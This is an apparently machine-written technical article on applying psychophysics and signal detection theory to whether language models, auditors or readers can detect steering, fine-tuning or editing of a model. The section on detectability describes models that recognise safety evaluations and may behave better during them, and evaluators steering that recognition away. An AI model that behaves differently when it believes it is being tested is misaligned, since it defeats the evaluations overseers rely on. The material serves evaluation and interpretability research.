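# Using psychophysics to measure how detectable an intervention on a language model is

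## Interventions on a language model and the observers who might notice them

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how the physical strength of a stimulus relates to what an observer perceives. A typical experiment measures how bright a flash of light must be before a person notices it. Since 2025, researchers have run similar experiments on language models. They make a deliberate change inside a model, vary the size of the change, and measure how large it must be before an observer can detect it. The change is called an intervention, and it serves as the stimulus. The observer judges whether an intervention took place, and can be the altered model itself, an outside test, or a person reading the model's text.

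### Layers and the residual stream

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform it at each token separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the connection between these layers the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every earlier layer. Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a vector that a researcher adds halfway up the stack can still affect the output at the top, where the model converts the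 stream into a probability for every possible next token.

An intervention can change a language model's weights or its activations. Training produces the weights, which are the same for every prompt. The model computes its activations, including the residual stream, afresh for each prompt.

### Steering

Activation steering changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. The researcher first needs a vector that stands for some concept. Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Claude models the prompt "Tell me about {word}", recorded the residual stream at one layer just before the answer began, and subtracted the average recording for other words. What the prompts have in common largely cancels, and a direction particular to the word remains:

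v = h(concept) − average of h(b) over the baseline words b

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, used the same recipe with 152 neutral baseline words such as "table" and "lamp". While the model processes a new prompt, the researcher then adds the vector to the residual stream H at a chosen layer, often about two thirds of the way up:

H′ = H + αv

The number α is the strength. Lindsey uses the term "concept injection" for steering a model with a known concept and then asking it about its internal state.

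Doubling α doubles the vector added to the residual stream, but values of α from different papers aren't directly comparable because the papers scale their vectors differently. Fonseca Rivera and Africa leave each vector at its natural length, whereas Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, first scale every vector to length one. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) expresses the dose relative to the typical length of the residual stream, so a dose of 0.3 adds a vector 30% of that length. A strength of 4 in one paper may therefore be a far larger disturbance than a strength of 4 in another. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), practitioners choose α largely by trial and error, since too small a value fails to change behaviour and too large a value can degrade performance.

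### Fine-tuning and knowledge editing

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, and each training step shifts the weights a little. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of such small changes, with models fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, using one example per step. The benchmark also includes models with random noise added to every weight and models with some weights deleted. The strength of these changes is the standard deviation of the noise or the fraction of weights deleted. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) writes weight changes in a form that closely resembles steering: new weights = old weights + εh, where h is a direction of length one and ε is the size of the change.

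Knowledge editing has a narrower aim, for instance to make a model name a different city as the capital of a country while it answers everything else as before. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain the most common family of methods. An editor treats one weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory. A vector k that represents the query goes in, and the vector Wk, which encodes the stored answer, comes out. To replace that answer with a new one, u, the editor adds a small matrix ΔW to W. In the simplest version

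ΔW = (u − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

Multiplying W + ΔW by k gives exactly u, and any input at right angles to k gives the same output as before.

The strength of an edit can mean the size of ΔW. Over a series of edits it can also mean their number, but that scale is uneven because a late edit can be a much bigger intervention than the first. Liu and colleagues found that earlier edits enlarge W, which makes later edits write larger values, so W grows roughly exponentially. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), the weights of a model edited with one method grew dramatically at around the 6,000th of 10,000 edits, just as the model's accuracy on a language-understanding test fell sharply.

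### Who or what observes

Psychophysicists mostly study people, but Hexley, Morimoto and Spitschan (2023) write in the handbook chapter *Psychophysics* that an observer can be any organism with overt behaviour, or even an algorithm. Work on language models uses three kinds of observer, which have access to different things.

The altered model is the only observer with the disturbance inside it. Researchers question it in plain language, for example by asking "Do you detect an injected thought?" A second language model often classifies the replies, as in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), but the altered model is still the observer because the second model only grades its answers.

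An outside judge or test relies on the model's output. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent each model the single letter "x", requested one token in return, and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They compared the averages from two sets of requests with a statistical test, which could detect a single step of fine-tuning. The method requires access to these log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, disclosed.

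A human reader has only the text. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a Llama 3 model towards six emotions at eight strengths, including zero, and collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. Steering strength had a large effect on how much disgust or fear readers perceived, but almost none on how much surprise they perceived. The participants rated emotional intensity and comprehensibility. Nobody asked them whether someone had tampered with the model, so their ratings are only indirect evidence of whether they could have detected the steering.

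### From Fechner's thresholds to signal detection theory

Gustav Theodor Fechner gave psychophysics its formal shape in the 1860s. Its working unit became the threshold, the lowest level of a stimulus at which an observer reaches some fixed performance. A detection threshold concerns whether a stimulus is there at all, and a discrimination threshold concerns the smallest difference between two stimuli that an observer can notice. Weber's law describes that smallest difference, ΔI, as a constant fraction of the background intensity I:

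ΔI / I = k

If k were 0.02, a person holding 100 grams would notice an extra 2 grams, but a person holding a kilogram would need an extra 20 grams to notice a difference. Fechner extended this into a law of sensation. He proposed that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation.

Cheryl Olman explains in the textbook chapter *Psychometric Functions* (2022) that an observer's responses to the same stimulus vary, so performance rises gradually along an S-shaped curve rather than jumping at a sharp threshold. The experimenter picks a level on that curve, such as 80% correct, and defines the threshold as the stimulus that produces it.

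When asked whether they noticed something, two people with equally good eyesight can give very different numbers of yes answers, because one says yes on a hunch and the other only when sure. Researchers can measure eyesight and caution separately using signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 book. The theory assumes that each trial gives the observer some amount of evidence, which fluctuates even when there is no stimulus, and that the observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average evidence with and without a stimulus, and the criterion (c) is the position of the cut-off. Experimenters can also avoid relying on a criterion by using a forced choice, in which one of several items always contains the stimulus and the observer has to say which.

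The theory needs little change to work for language models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to models that must decide whether to act, where a hit is acting when the model should and a false alarm is acting when it should not.

### Trials and their four outcomes

A trial is one presentation followed by one answer. The researcher alters the model for intervention trials and leaves it unaltered for control trials, which psychophysicists also call catch trials. Each trial in a yes/no experiment therefore has four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented.

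| | Observer reports an intervention | Observer reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 intervention trials | 40 hits | 60 misses |
| 100 control trials | 10 false alarms | 90 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 40% (40 of 100 intervention trials), and the false-alarm rate is 10% (10 of 100 control trials). AI papers usually call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Statisticians call a false alarm a Type I error and a miss a Type II error.

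A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which is how often the observer reports an intervention when there was none. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives an example from the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the model before its developers trained it to be an assistant. The model reported an injected thought on about 40% of intervention trials and 42.3% of control trials, so it was not telling them apart at all.

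### Why detectability matters

Developers test models for dangerous behaviour before release, and a model that recognises the test may behave better during it than in use. Some evaluators try to remove this recognition by steering. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, suppresses the internal direction associated with awareness of being evaluated and checks whether its measure of self-preservation changes. Fonseca Rivera and Africa point out that evaluators who use steering this way assume, but rarely state, that the model cannot detect the change to its activations. If it can, the steering itself is a sign that the model is being tested.

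The assumption looks reasonable for many models without special training, but poor for models trained to report injections. Before fine-tuning, the seven models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested reported at most 8.1% of injections. After fine-tuning, the best model reported 95.5% of injections of concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms on unmodified prompts.

Such an evaluation would still be hard to interpret even if the model did not detect the steering. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) identified neurons that carry both evaluation awareness and the tendency to refuse requests. Steering may therefore change refusals directly, whether or not it changes the model's recognition of the test.

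People who use a model through a provider's API have everyday reasons to notice changes to it. Developers want their applications to keep working, researchers want to repeat their experiments, and a regulator that has checked a model assumes the provider will keep serving it. Providers can change a model without notice, sometimes by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Substituting a different model seems less common. When *Forty Questions* (2026) compared one-word answers from 96 endpoints with those of known models, 92 endpoints matched the advertised model and one was clearly serving a substitute.

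An auditor also has to decide which changes count. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) stress in *API-TAIL* that honest providers serve the same model in many legitimate ways, so a test that reacts to every difference would wrongly flag honest providers.

### Changing, telling and saying

Studies of detectability conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the model's behaviour changed, whether an observer can tell that there was an intervention, and whether the observer says so.

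Hahami and colleagues injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the strongest setting, in the earliest layer, the injection raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 points, measured in the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The same injection raised it by 3.22 points on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injection had made the model more inclined to say yes in general, so its yes carried no information about the injection. But the model could detect something that the yes/no question hadn't revealed. When the researchers injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which, it chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance.

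The opposite failure occurs when an observer detects an intervention but does not report it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the assistant version of Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at a fairly low strength. When the researchers removed an internal direction linked to refusing requests, the figure rose to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They conclude that training the model to deny having thoughts had suppressed its reports. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found a similar pattern inside two other models. After an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times their level in control trials, but the late layers then lowered them again before the model answered.

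A statistical test has a cut-off rather than this kind of reluctance. The auditor sets this cut-off in advance by choosing how many false alarms to tolerate, and a strict choice will make a sensitive test miss small changes it could otherwise detect.

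## Theory: sensitivity, criterion and the best possible detector

Signal detection theory assumes that an observer says yes whenever the evidence on a trial exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. Researchers can calculate sensitivity and the criterion from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate if they also make an assumption about how the evidence varies.

### The equal-variance Gaussian model

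In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and an intervention raises its mean without changing its standard deviation. The units of evidence are arbitrary, so we can set the mean on control trials to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The mean on intervention trials is then the sensitivity, d′. We call the cut-off k.

Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with average 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(−1.5) is about 7%. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of the control curve that lies above the cut-off, and the hit rate H is the share of the intervention curve that does:

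FA = Φ(−k)

H = Φ(d′ − k)

The function z reverses Φ, so z(84%) is about 1. Applying z to both lines gives z(FA) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k, and subtracting one from the other removes the cut-off:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The criterion c is the distance from the cut-off to the point midway between the two curves, where the evidence favours neither answer. That midpoint lies at d′/2, so

c = k − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

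A positive c means the observer leans towards answering "no". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning.

The invented counts in the table of four outcomes above give a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The corresponding z values are −0.25 and −1.28, so d′ is about 1.03 and c is about 0.77. This observer can tell the two kinds of trial apart to some extent and is fairly cautious about saying yes.

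Simpler scores mix sensitivity and criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov's examples include the hit rate, the percentage of correct answers, and the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* gives an example from When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a software tool when it should. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

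### One observer with different cut-offs

Suppose a hypothetical observer has sensitivity d′ = 3α to steering of strength α, and says yes only when the evidence exceeds 4.5. At α = 1, the evidence on intervention trials averages 3, so the observer detects Φ(3 − 4.5), or about 7%, of them. At α = 2, the average is 6 and the observer detects about 93%. The false alarm rate is about 3 in a million control trials.

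The same observer would give very different answers with other cut-offs. These are the rates at α = 1, where d′ is always 3:

| Cut-off k | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.0003% | 7% | 3.0 |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 93% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% | −1.5 |

Moving the cut-off from 4.5 to 1.5 raises the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate from 7 to 87 percentage points, although the observer's sensitivity stays the same.

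Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. An observer who can't detect the intervention at all has a curve that runs along the diagonal, because every extra hit costs an equal share of false alarms. A more sensitive observer's curve bows further towards the top left corner. In the equal-variance model the curve has the formula

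H = Φ(d′ + z(FA))

which makes it possible to compare observers at the same false-alarm rate. If the example observer accepted 1% false alarms, it would report 75% of injections at α = 1.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises sensitivity without depending on a single cut-off. It is 0.5 for an observer who is guessing and 1 for a perfect one. Whatever the shapes of the two evidence distributions, the AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen intervention trial produces more evidence than a randomly chosen control trial. With equal-variance Gaussian evidence, the AUC is Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.98 for the example observer at α = 1.

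A plain yes/no experiment gives only one point on the curve. Experimenters get more points by asking for confidence ratings. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that a scale with six ratings gives five points, because each boundary between ratings can serve as a cut-off. A researcher with access to a language model's output probabilities can use the probability of "yes" as the rating instead of asking for one.

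The criterion c can change with steering strength even when the observer's cut-off doesn't. The example observer's cut-off stays at 4.5, but c falls from 3.0 at α = 1 to 1.5 at α = 2 because the midpoint between the curves moves. Someone who saw only c might conclude that stronger steering had made the observer bolder. *What Do Models of Visual Perception Tell Us about Visual Phenomenology?* (2022) illustrates the same problem in human vision, where c can change because the cut-off moved or because the distributions did. The cut-off k, calculated as −z(FA), avoids this problem when the control trials stay the same, because it doesn't depend on the intervention trials.

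### Forced choice

In two-alternative forced choice, the observer sees one altered item and one unaltered item and has to say which is which. The best strategy is to choose the item with more evidence. The difference between the two amounts of evidence averages d′. Its standard deviation is √2, because the independent variation of the two items adds up. The observer is correct when the difference is above zero, so

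proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

This is also the area under the ROC curve. It doesn't depend on the observer's cut-off, so an observer who almost never says yes can still score highly.

With m alternatives, the altered item must produce more evidence than all m − 1 others. If its evidence has the value x, each unaltered item falls below it with probability Φ(x), and all of them do with probability Φ(x) multiplied by itself m − 1 times. Averaging over the possible values of x gives the formula that Hacker and Ratcliff (1979) used in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*:

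proportion correct = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here φ is the height of the normal curve, and the integral runs over all values of x. Their tables give approximately these results:

| d′ | 2 alternatives | 4 alternatives | 10 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 1 | 76% | 55% | 34% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 67% |
| 3 | 98% | 96% | 90% |

Scores from different designs need converting to sensitivity (d′) before they can be compared. Choosing correctly 67% of the time among ten items requires twice the sensitivity needed to choose correctly 76% of the time between two. Hahami and colleagues' best result, 88% correct among ten sentences, corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9.

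The conversion assumes that the observer doesn't favor any position, for example by always picking the first sentence when in doubt. It also becomes unreliable near 100% correct. With two alternatives, 98% correct corresponds to a d′ of 2.90 and 99% to 3.29, so one more correct answer in a hundred trials changes the estimate by 0.39. Near 50%, one more correct answer changes it by less than 0.04.

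### When the two spreads differ

An intervention can change how much the evidence varies as well as its average. For instance, a steering vector might have a strong effect with some prompts and hardly any with others, which would make the intervention curve wider than the control curve. When the curves differ in width, the d′ given by the formula depends on the cut-off.

Suppose the evidence has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on intervention trials, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on control trials. With a cut-off of 1, the observer has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.67. With a cut-off of 3, the rates fall to 25% and 0.1%, and the formula gives a d′ of 2.33. The distributions of evidence are the same in both cases, so the apparent gain in sensitivity comes entirely from the stricter cut-off.

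*Don’t use d′ for visual detection* describes this problem in experiments on human vision. Across eleven datasets, d′ overestimated performance relative to an alternative called d_a, and conservative observers could get inflated values. The alternative divides the distance between the averages by a compromise between the two spreads. If the intervention average is M and its standard deviation is σ, with 0 and 1 on control trials,

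d_a = M / √[(1 + σ²)/2]

The result is 1.57 in the example above, wherever the cut-off lies. When σ is 1, d_a equals d′. The area under the ROC curve is Φ(d_a/√2) for any σ.

Ratings can show whether the spreads are equal, which a single hit rate and false-alarm rate can't. Plotting z(H) against z(FA) at several rating cut-offs gives a straight line whose slope is the control spread divided by the intervention spread, so a slope below 1 means the intervention curve is wider. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found slopes below 1 in every condition when language models answered factual questions, so equal variance isn't a safe assumption for language models.

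### Zero false alarms

Language models often produce no false alarms, and d′ then has no finite value, because the z value of a rate falls without limit as the rate approaches zero. The observer's true false-alarm rate is probably above zero, but the experiment had too few control trials to reveal it.

The usual remedy is the log-linear correction. The researcher adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and adds 1 to the number of intervention trials and to the number of control trials. With no false alarms in N control trials, the corrected rate is

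FA = 0.5 / (N + 1)

This value depends entirely on the number of control trials. The next table shows an observer with a 40% hit rate and no false alarms, in experiments with equal numbers of intervention and control trials. The last column gives the upper 95% confidence limit on the true false-alarm rate.

| Control trials | Corrected false-alarm rate | Corrected d′ | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
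|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4% | 1.74 | 14% |
| 60 | 0.8% | 2.15 | 4.9% |
| 125 | 0.4% | 2.40 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 3.04 | 0.3% |

The observer behaves the same way in every row, but d′ rises from 1.74 to 3.04 because the experiment gets larger. Two studies of identical models could therefore report different sensitivities if they used different numbers of control trials.

To calculate the last column, suppose an observer has a true false-alarm rate of 5%. The chance of answering correctly is 0.95 on each control trial and 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, on all 60. Zero false alarms in 60 trials are therefore compatible with a true rate of almost 5%. At that rate, an observer with 40% hits would have a d′ of only 1.4. As a rule of thumb, when there are no false alarms, the upper limit on the true rate is 3 divided by the number of control trials. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found no false alarms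 in 125 control trials, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%.

These limits assume the trials are independent. A model that always outputs its most probable next token gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, so repeating one control prompt 60 times provides no more information than using it once.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, simulated thousands of experiments to compare the log-linear correction with another common rule, which changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N). With the log-linear correction, the average d′ was always too low but approached the true value as the number of trials grew. The other rule was usually less accurate and could make the average d′ too high or too low.

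Both corrections are least accurate when the observer's criterion is extreme. In one of Hautus's simulations, an observer with a true d′ of 1 said yes on 95% of control trials and almost every intervention trial. With 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56. By symmetry, the same error affects an observer who says yes on 5% of intervention trials and 0.4% of control trials. Many untrained language models behave in roughly this way. Further simulations in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'* (Chen, Daly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the number of trials and the difficulty of the task can also distort the estimate. Reporting the raw counts as well as d′ lets readers apply a different correction.

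### The best possible detector of a steering vector

Researchers can estimate sensitivity from answers. For steering, Fonseca Rivera and Africa instead derive it from the activations, by working out how well the best possible detector could do.

Let h be the residual stream at the layer and token where the researcher adds the vector. (The steering formula above called it H, which now stands for the hit rate.) For a prompt x, they assume that h varies around an average μ(x) according to a Gaussian distribution with many dimensions. Its covariance matrix Σ records how much the stream varies in each direction and which variations occur together. Steering adds αv, which moves the average and leaves Σ unchanged:

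without steering: h ~ N(μ(x), Σ)

with steering: h ~ N(μ(x) + αv, Σ)

The detector sees the difference between the stream and its expected value for that prompt, r = h − μ(x). It has to decide which of the two distributions r came from, and the natural way is to calculate how much more probable r is with steering than without. The logarithm of that ratio is

α vᵀΣ⁻¹r − ½α² vᵀΣ⁻¹v

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from 1933, no test with the same false-alarm rate has a higher hit rate than one that says yes when this ratio exceeds a cut-off. For a given vector and strength, only r changes from trial to trial. The detector can therefore ignore the second term and the factor α, and compare a simpler quantity with a cut-off of its own:

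s = vᵀΣ⁻¹r

Engineers call this a matched filter. It measures how far the stream has moved in the direction of v, and Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which the stream already varies a lot. The formula for s doesn't contain α, so the same detector is best at every positive strength. If the sign of α is unknown, Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest using the absolute value of s.

The many dimensions of the residual stream have now become one number, just as signal detection theory requires. Write δ for vᵀΣ⁻¹v. Without steering, s has an average of 0 and a variance of δ. With steering, its average is αδ and its variance is still δ. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

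d′ = αδ / √δ = α√δ = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Fonseca Rivera and Africa call this quantity the signal-to-noise ratio, but it is exactly the d′ of the equal-variance model. It grows in proportion to α, so doubling the strength doubles the sensitivity. With a cut-off k in standard units, the yes-rate is

H = Φ(α√δ − k)

This is a cumulative Gaussian in α, the S-shaped curve made by adding up a bell curve from left to right. It reaches 50% at α = k/√δ and has a standard deviation of 1/√δ. In the worked example, √δ is 3 and k is 4.5, so the curve reaches 50% at α = 1.5.

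Under this formula, two steering vectors of the same length can differ greatly in detectability. Suppose the residual stream varies independently in two directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 10 in the second. A vector of length 3 gives d′ = 3α in the first direction but only 0.3α in the second, where it is small relative to the ordinary variation.

A detector also loses sensitivity if its weights are chosen for a different direction from the one injected. If it uses the best weights for v but the researcher injects another vector u, its sensitivity is α√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) multiplied by the cosine of the angle between u and v, measured after rescaling the stream so that it varies equally in all directions. When that angle is 90°, the detector's sensitivity to u is zero, however strong the injection is. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's experiments broadly agree with this, as models trained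 on one kind of vector missed vectors of the same length in other directions.

### Detecting and identifying an unknown concept

The derivation assumes that the detector is given the vector to look for. A model asked "Do you detect an injected thought?" usually has no such information. Fonseca Rivera and Africa extend the argument to identification by giving the detector one template for each possible concept. The detector scores each template and selects the concept whose template scores highest.

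If the templates are equally detectable and at right angles to one another in the rescaled stream, identifying the concept is the same problem as forced choice with one alternative per concept. With a d′ of 3, the detector would pick the right concept out of 1,000 about 41% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

Detection is harder when the concept is unknown, because each template the detector checks adds another chance for ordinary variation to cause a false alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, a detector with one template needs a cut-off of 2.3, and a detector with 1,000 needs about 4.3. At a d′ of 3, this increase reduces the share of injections reported from 75% to about 11%. The example observer's cut-off of 4.5 may therefore be close to a sensible choice for an unknown concept, even if it looks like extreme reluctance to say yes. A low yes-rate from a language model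 could reflect reluctance, uncertainty about the concept, or something else, and the yes-rate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### Where a real model may break the assumptions

The largest simplification concerns the source of the noise. A language model computes the same activations h every time it processes the same prompt. Fonseca Rivera and Africa treat Σ as the variation across similar prompts. In effect, Σ represents the detector's uncertainty about what the activations would have been without the intervention. An outsider with an unaltered copy of the model could run the same prompt through both and find the exact difference, but the steered model has no clean copy to compare itself with. Sensitivity therefore depends on how well an observer can predict the normal activations, and on which prompts the experimenter chooses.

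The model also isn't given μ(x) or Σ⁻¹. Fonseca Rivera and Africa argue that fine-tuning could teach a model to approximate them, since the calculation needs only weighted sums of activations and a baseline for the prompt. Without such training, we have no particular reason to expect a model to contain a good detector. The formula gives the best achievable performance under its assumptions, and a real model may fall far short of it.

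Sensitivity probably doesn't keep growing linearly indefinitely either. Most language models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, so once αv is much longer than the rest of the stream, increasing α further hardly changes the rescaled stream. Strong steering can also disrupt the computation that produces the answer and so lower the yes-rate, even though the disturbance is larger.

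The theory also assumes one cut-off for all trials, but an intervention can move the cut-off itself. Suppose that steering gives the model no evidence that it is being steered, but makes it readier to say yes to any question, lowering its cut-off from 2 to 0.5. The model then has 31% hits and 2% false alarms, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.5 even though the model detects nothing. Hahami and colleagues found this kind of general shift towards yes in Llama 3.1 8B by asking unrelated questions, since control trials without an injection can't reveal it.

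Finally, the derivation does not determine where a trained model will put its cut-off. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B on injections a quarter of the way through its layers, the model reported an injection on every control trial.

### One observer under two designs

The example observer, with d′ = 3α and a cut-off of 4.5, gives these results in the two designs:

| Strength α | d′ | Says yes | Correct in two-alternative forced choice |
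|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.01% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 86% |
| 1 | 3 | 7% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 6 | 93% | over 99.99% |

At α = 1, a yes/no experiment would suggest that the observer misses nearly all injections, but in a forced choice the same observer would pick the altered item about 98% of the time. The yes/no threshold, where the yes-rate reaches 50%, is α = 1.5, while the forced-choice threshold, where accuracy reaches 75% (halfway between chance and perfect), is about α = 0.32.

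The yes/no curve also looks abrupt, rising from 7% to 93% as the strength doubles. As Fonseca Rivera and Africa say, their theory predicts a sharp rise, but much of the sharpness comes from the strict cut-off. With a cut-off of 2 and the same sensitivity, the strength would have to increase sevenfold for the curve to rise from 7% to 93%. Plotting z(H) against α would test the theory more specifically, because it should give a straight line with slope √δ.

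The 50% threshold in a yes/no experiment is k/√δ, the cut-off divided by the sensitivity per unit of strength, so an observer can have a high threshold because it is insensitive or because it is cautious. Consistent with this relationship, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* found a correlation of 0.999 between c/d′ and the level of evidence at which the yes-rate crossed 50% for 21 language models. Some of that agreement is automatic because both measures came from the same answers.

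Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar ambiguity in research on people, who seemed to need a stronger stimulus to recognise swear words than neutral words. One interpretation was that people protect themselves by perceiving unpleasant words less well. But they may just wait until they are surer before reporting a swear word, because wrongly reporting one is more embarrassing than wrongly reporting a neutral word.

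Adding control trials helps only if there are enough of them. A second observer that is half as sensitive (d′ = 1.5α) and has a cut-off of 2.25 would also say yes on 50% of trials at α = 1.5, with a true false-alarm rate of 1.2%. With 60 control trials, this observer would produce no false alarms about 48% of the time, and its threshold and measured false-alarm rate could then both match the first observer's. A two-alternative forced-choice task would distinguish them, because the second observer needs a strength of about 0.64 to reach 75% correct, twice what the first needs.

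## Yes/no experiments: asking a model whether it was altered

The most direct way to find out whether a model can detect an intervention is to ask it. Most such experiments follow a design Jack Lindsey introduced in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

### Lindsey's concept-injection experiment

In the prompt, the user says they are an interpretability researcher who can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's mind. The user explains that half of the trials will contain an injected thought about a specific word and the other half will be controls, then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. On intervention trials, Lindsey added a concept vector from the line break before this question until the end of the model's answer. The experiment used 50 randomly chosen words as concepts and nine versions of Claude that Anthropic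 had released.

Because the injection continues during the answer, a model steered towards "bread" may start writing about bread and infer from this odd output that something was injected. To exclude such cases, Lindsey counted a response as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the responses.

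Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at a strength of 2 and at the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way up the model. None of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials.

If we treat the 20% as a hit rate and apply the log-linear correction to the false alarms, d′ and c are both about 1.7, so the model is moderately sensitive and very cautious. Both numbers are rough. With no false alarms in 100 control trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be 3%, which would put d′ at about 1.0. The scoring, however, underestimates d′, because a correct report of an injection doesn't count as a hit if the model names the wrong concept, while any claim to detect a thought on a control trial counts as a false alarm.

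Lindsey also tried other questions. A model steered towards a concept might claim to detect a thought just as an excuse to talk about that concept, so one variant of the prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Another variant left out the explanation of the experiment and asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Opus 4.1 answered yes on 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.5. The model was much more willing to say yes to this question, but its answers were a less reliable guide to whether there had been an injection. Only 2 of the 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised an injected concept.

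Detection also depended on the kind of vector. Opus 4.1 detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it detected only 9 out of 100. Among the concepts, it detected abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" most often.

Training also affected how readily the models said yes. Some of Anthropic's "helpful-only" models, which are trained to avoid refusing requests, often reported injected thoughts on control trials. Three of them still reported them significantly more often on intervention trials.

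Lindsey ran these experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results don't cover more recent frontier models. The follow-up studies below all used open-weight models, whose activations any researcher can change.

### The yes-bias objection

An injection can make a model more likely to say yes to any question, and control trials can't reveal this. Researchers therefore also inject the same vector and ask unrelated control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

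Lindsey made this check with a list of questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. However, counting answers can hide a large bias. A model chooses between "yes" and "no" by giving each a raw score, called a logit. If L is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and the model considers only these two answers, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Suppose that L starts at −4 for the detection question and at −12 for a control question about whether people can breathe underwater, because the model is much more confident that the answer to the control question is "no". An injection that adds 3 to both raises the probability of "yes" from 1.8% to 27% for the detection question, but only from 0.0006% to 0.012% for the control question. Someone who counted answers would see a large effect on the detection question and none on the control question, even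 though the injection raised L by the same amount for both.

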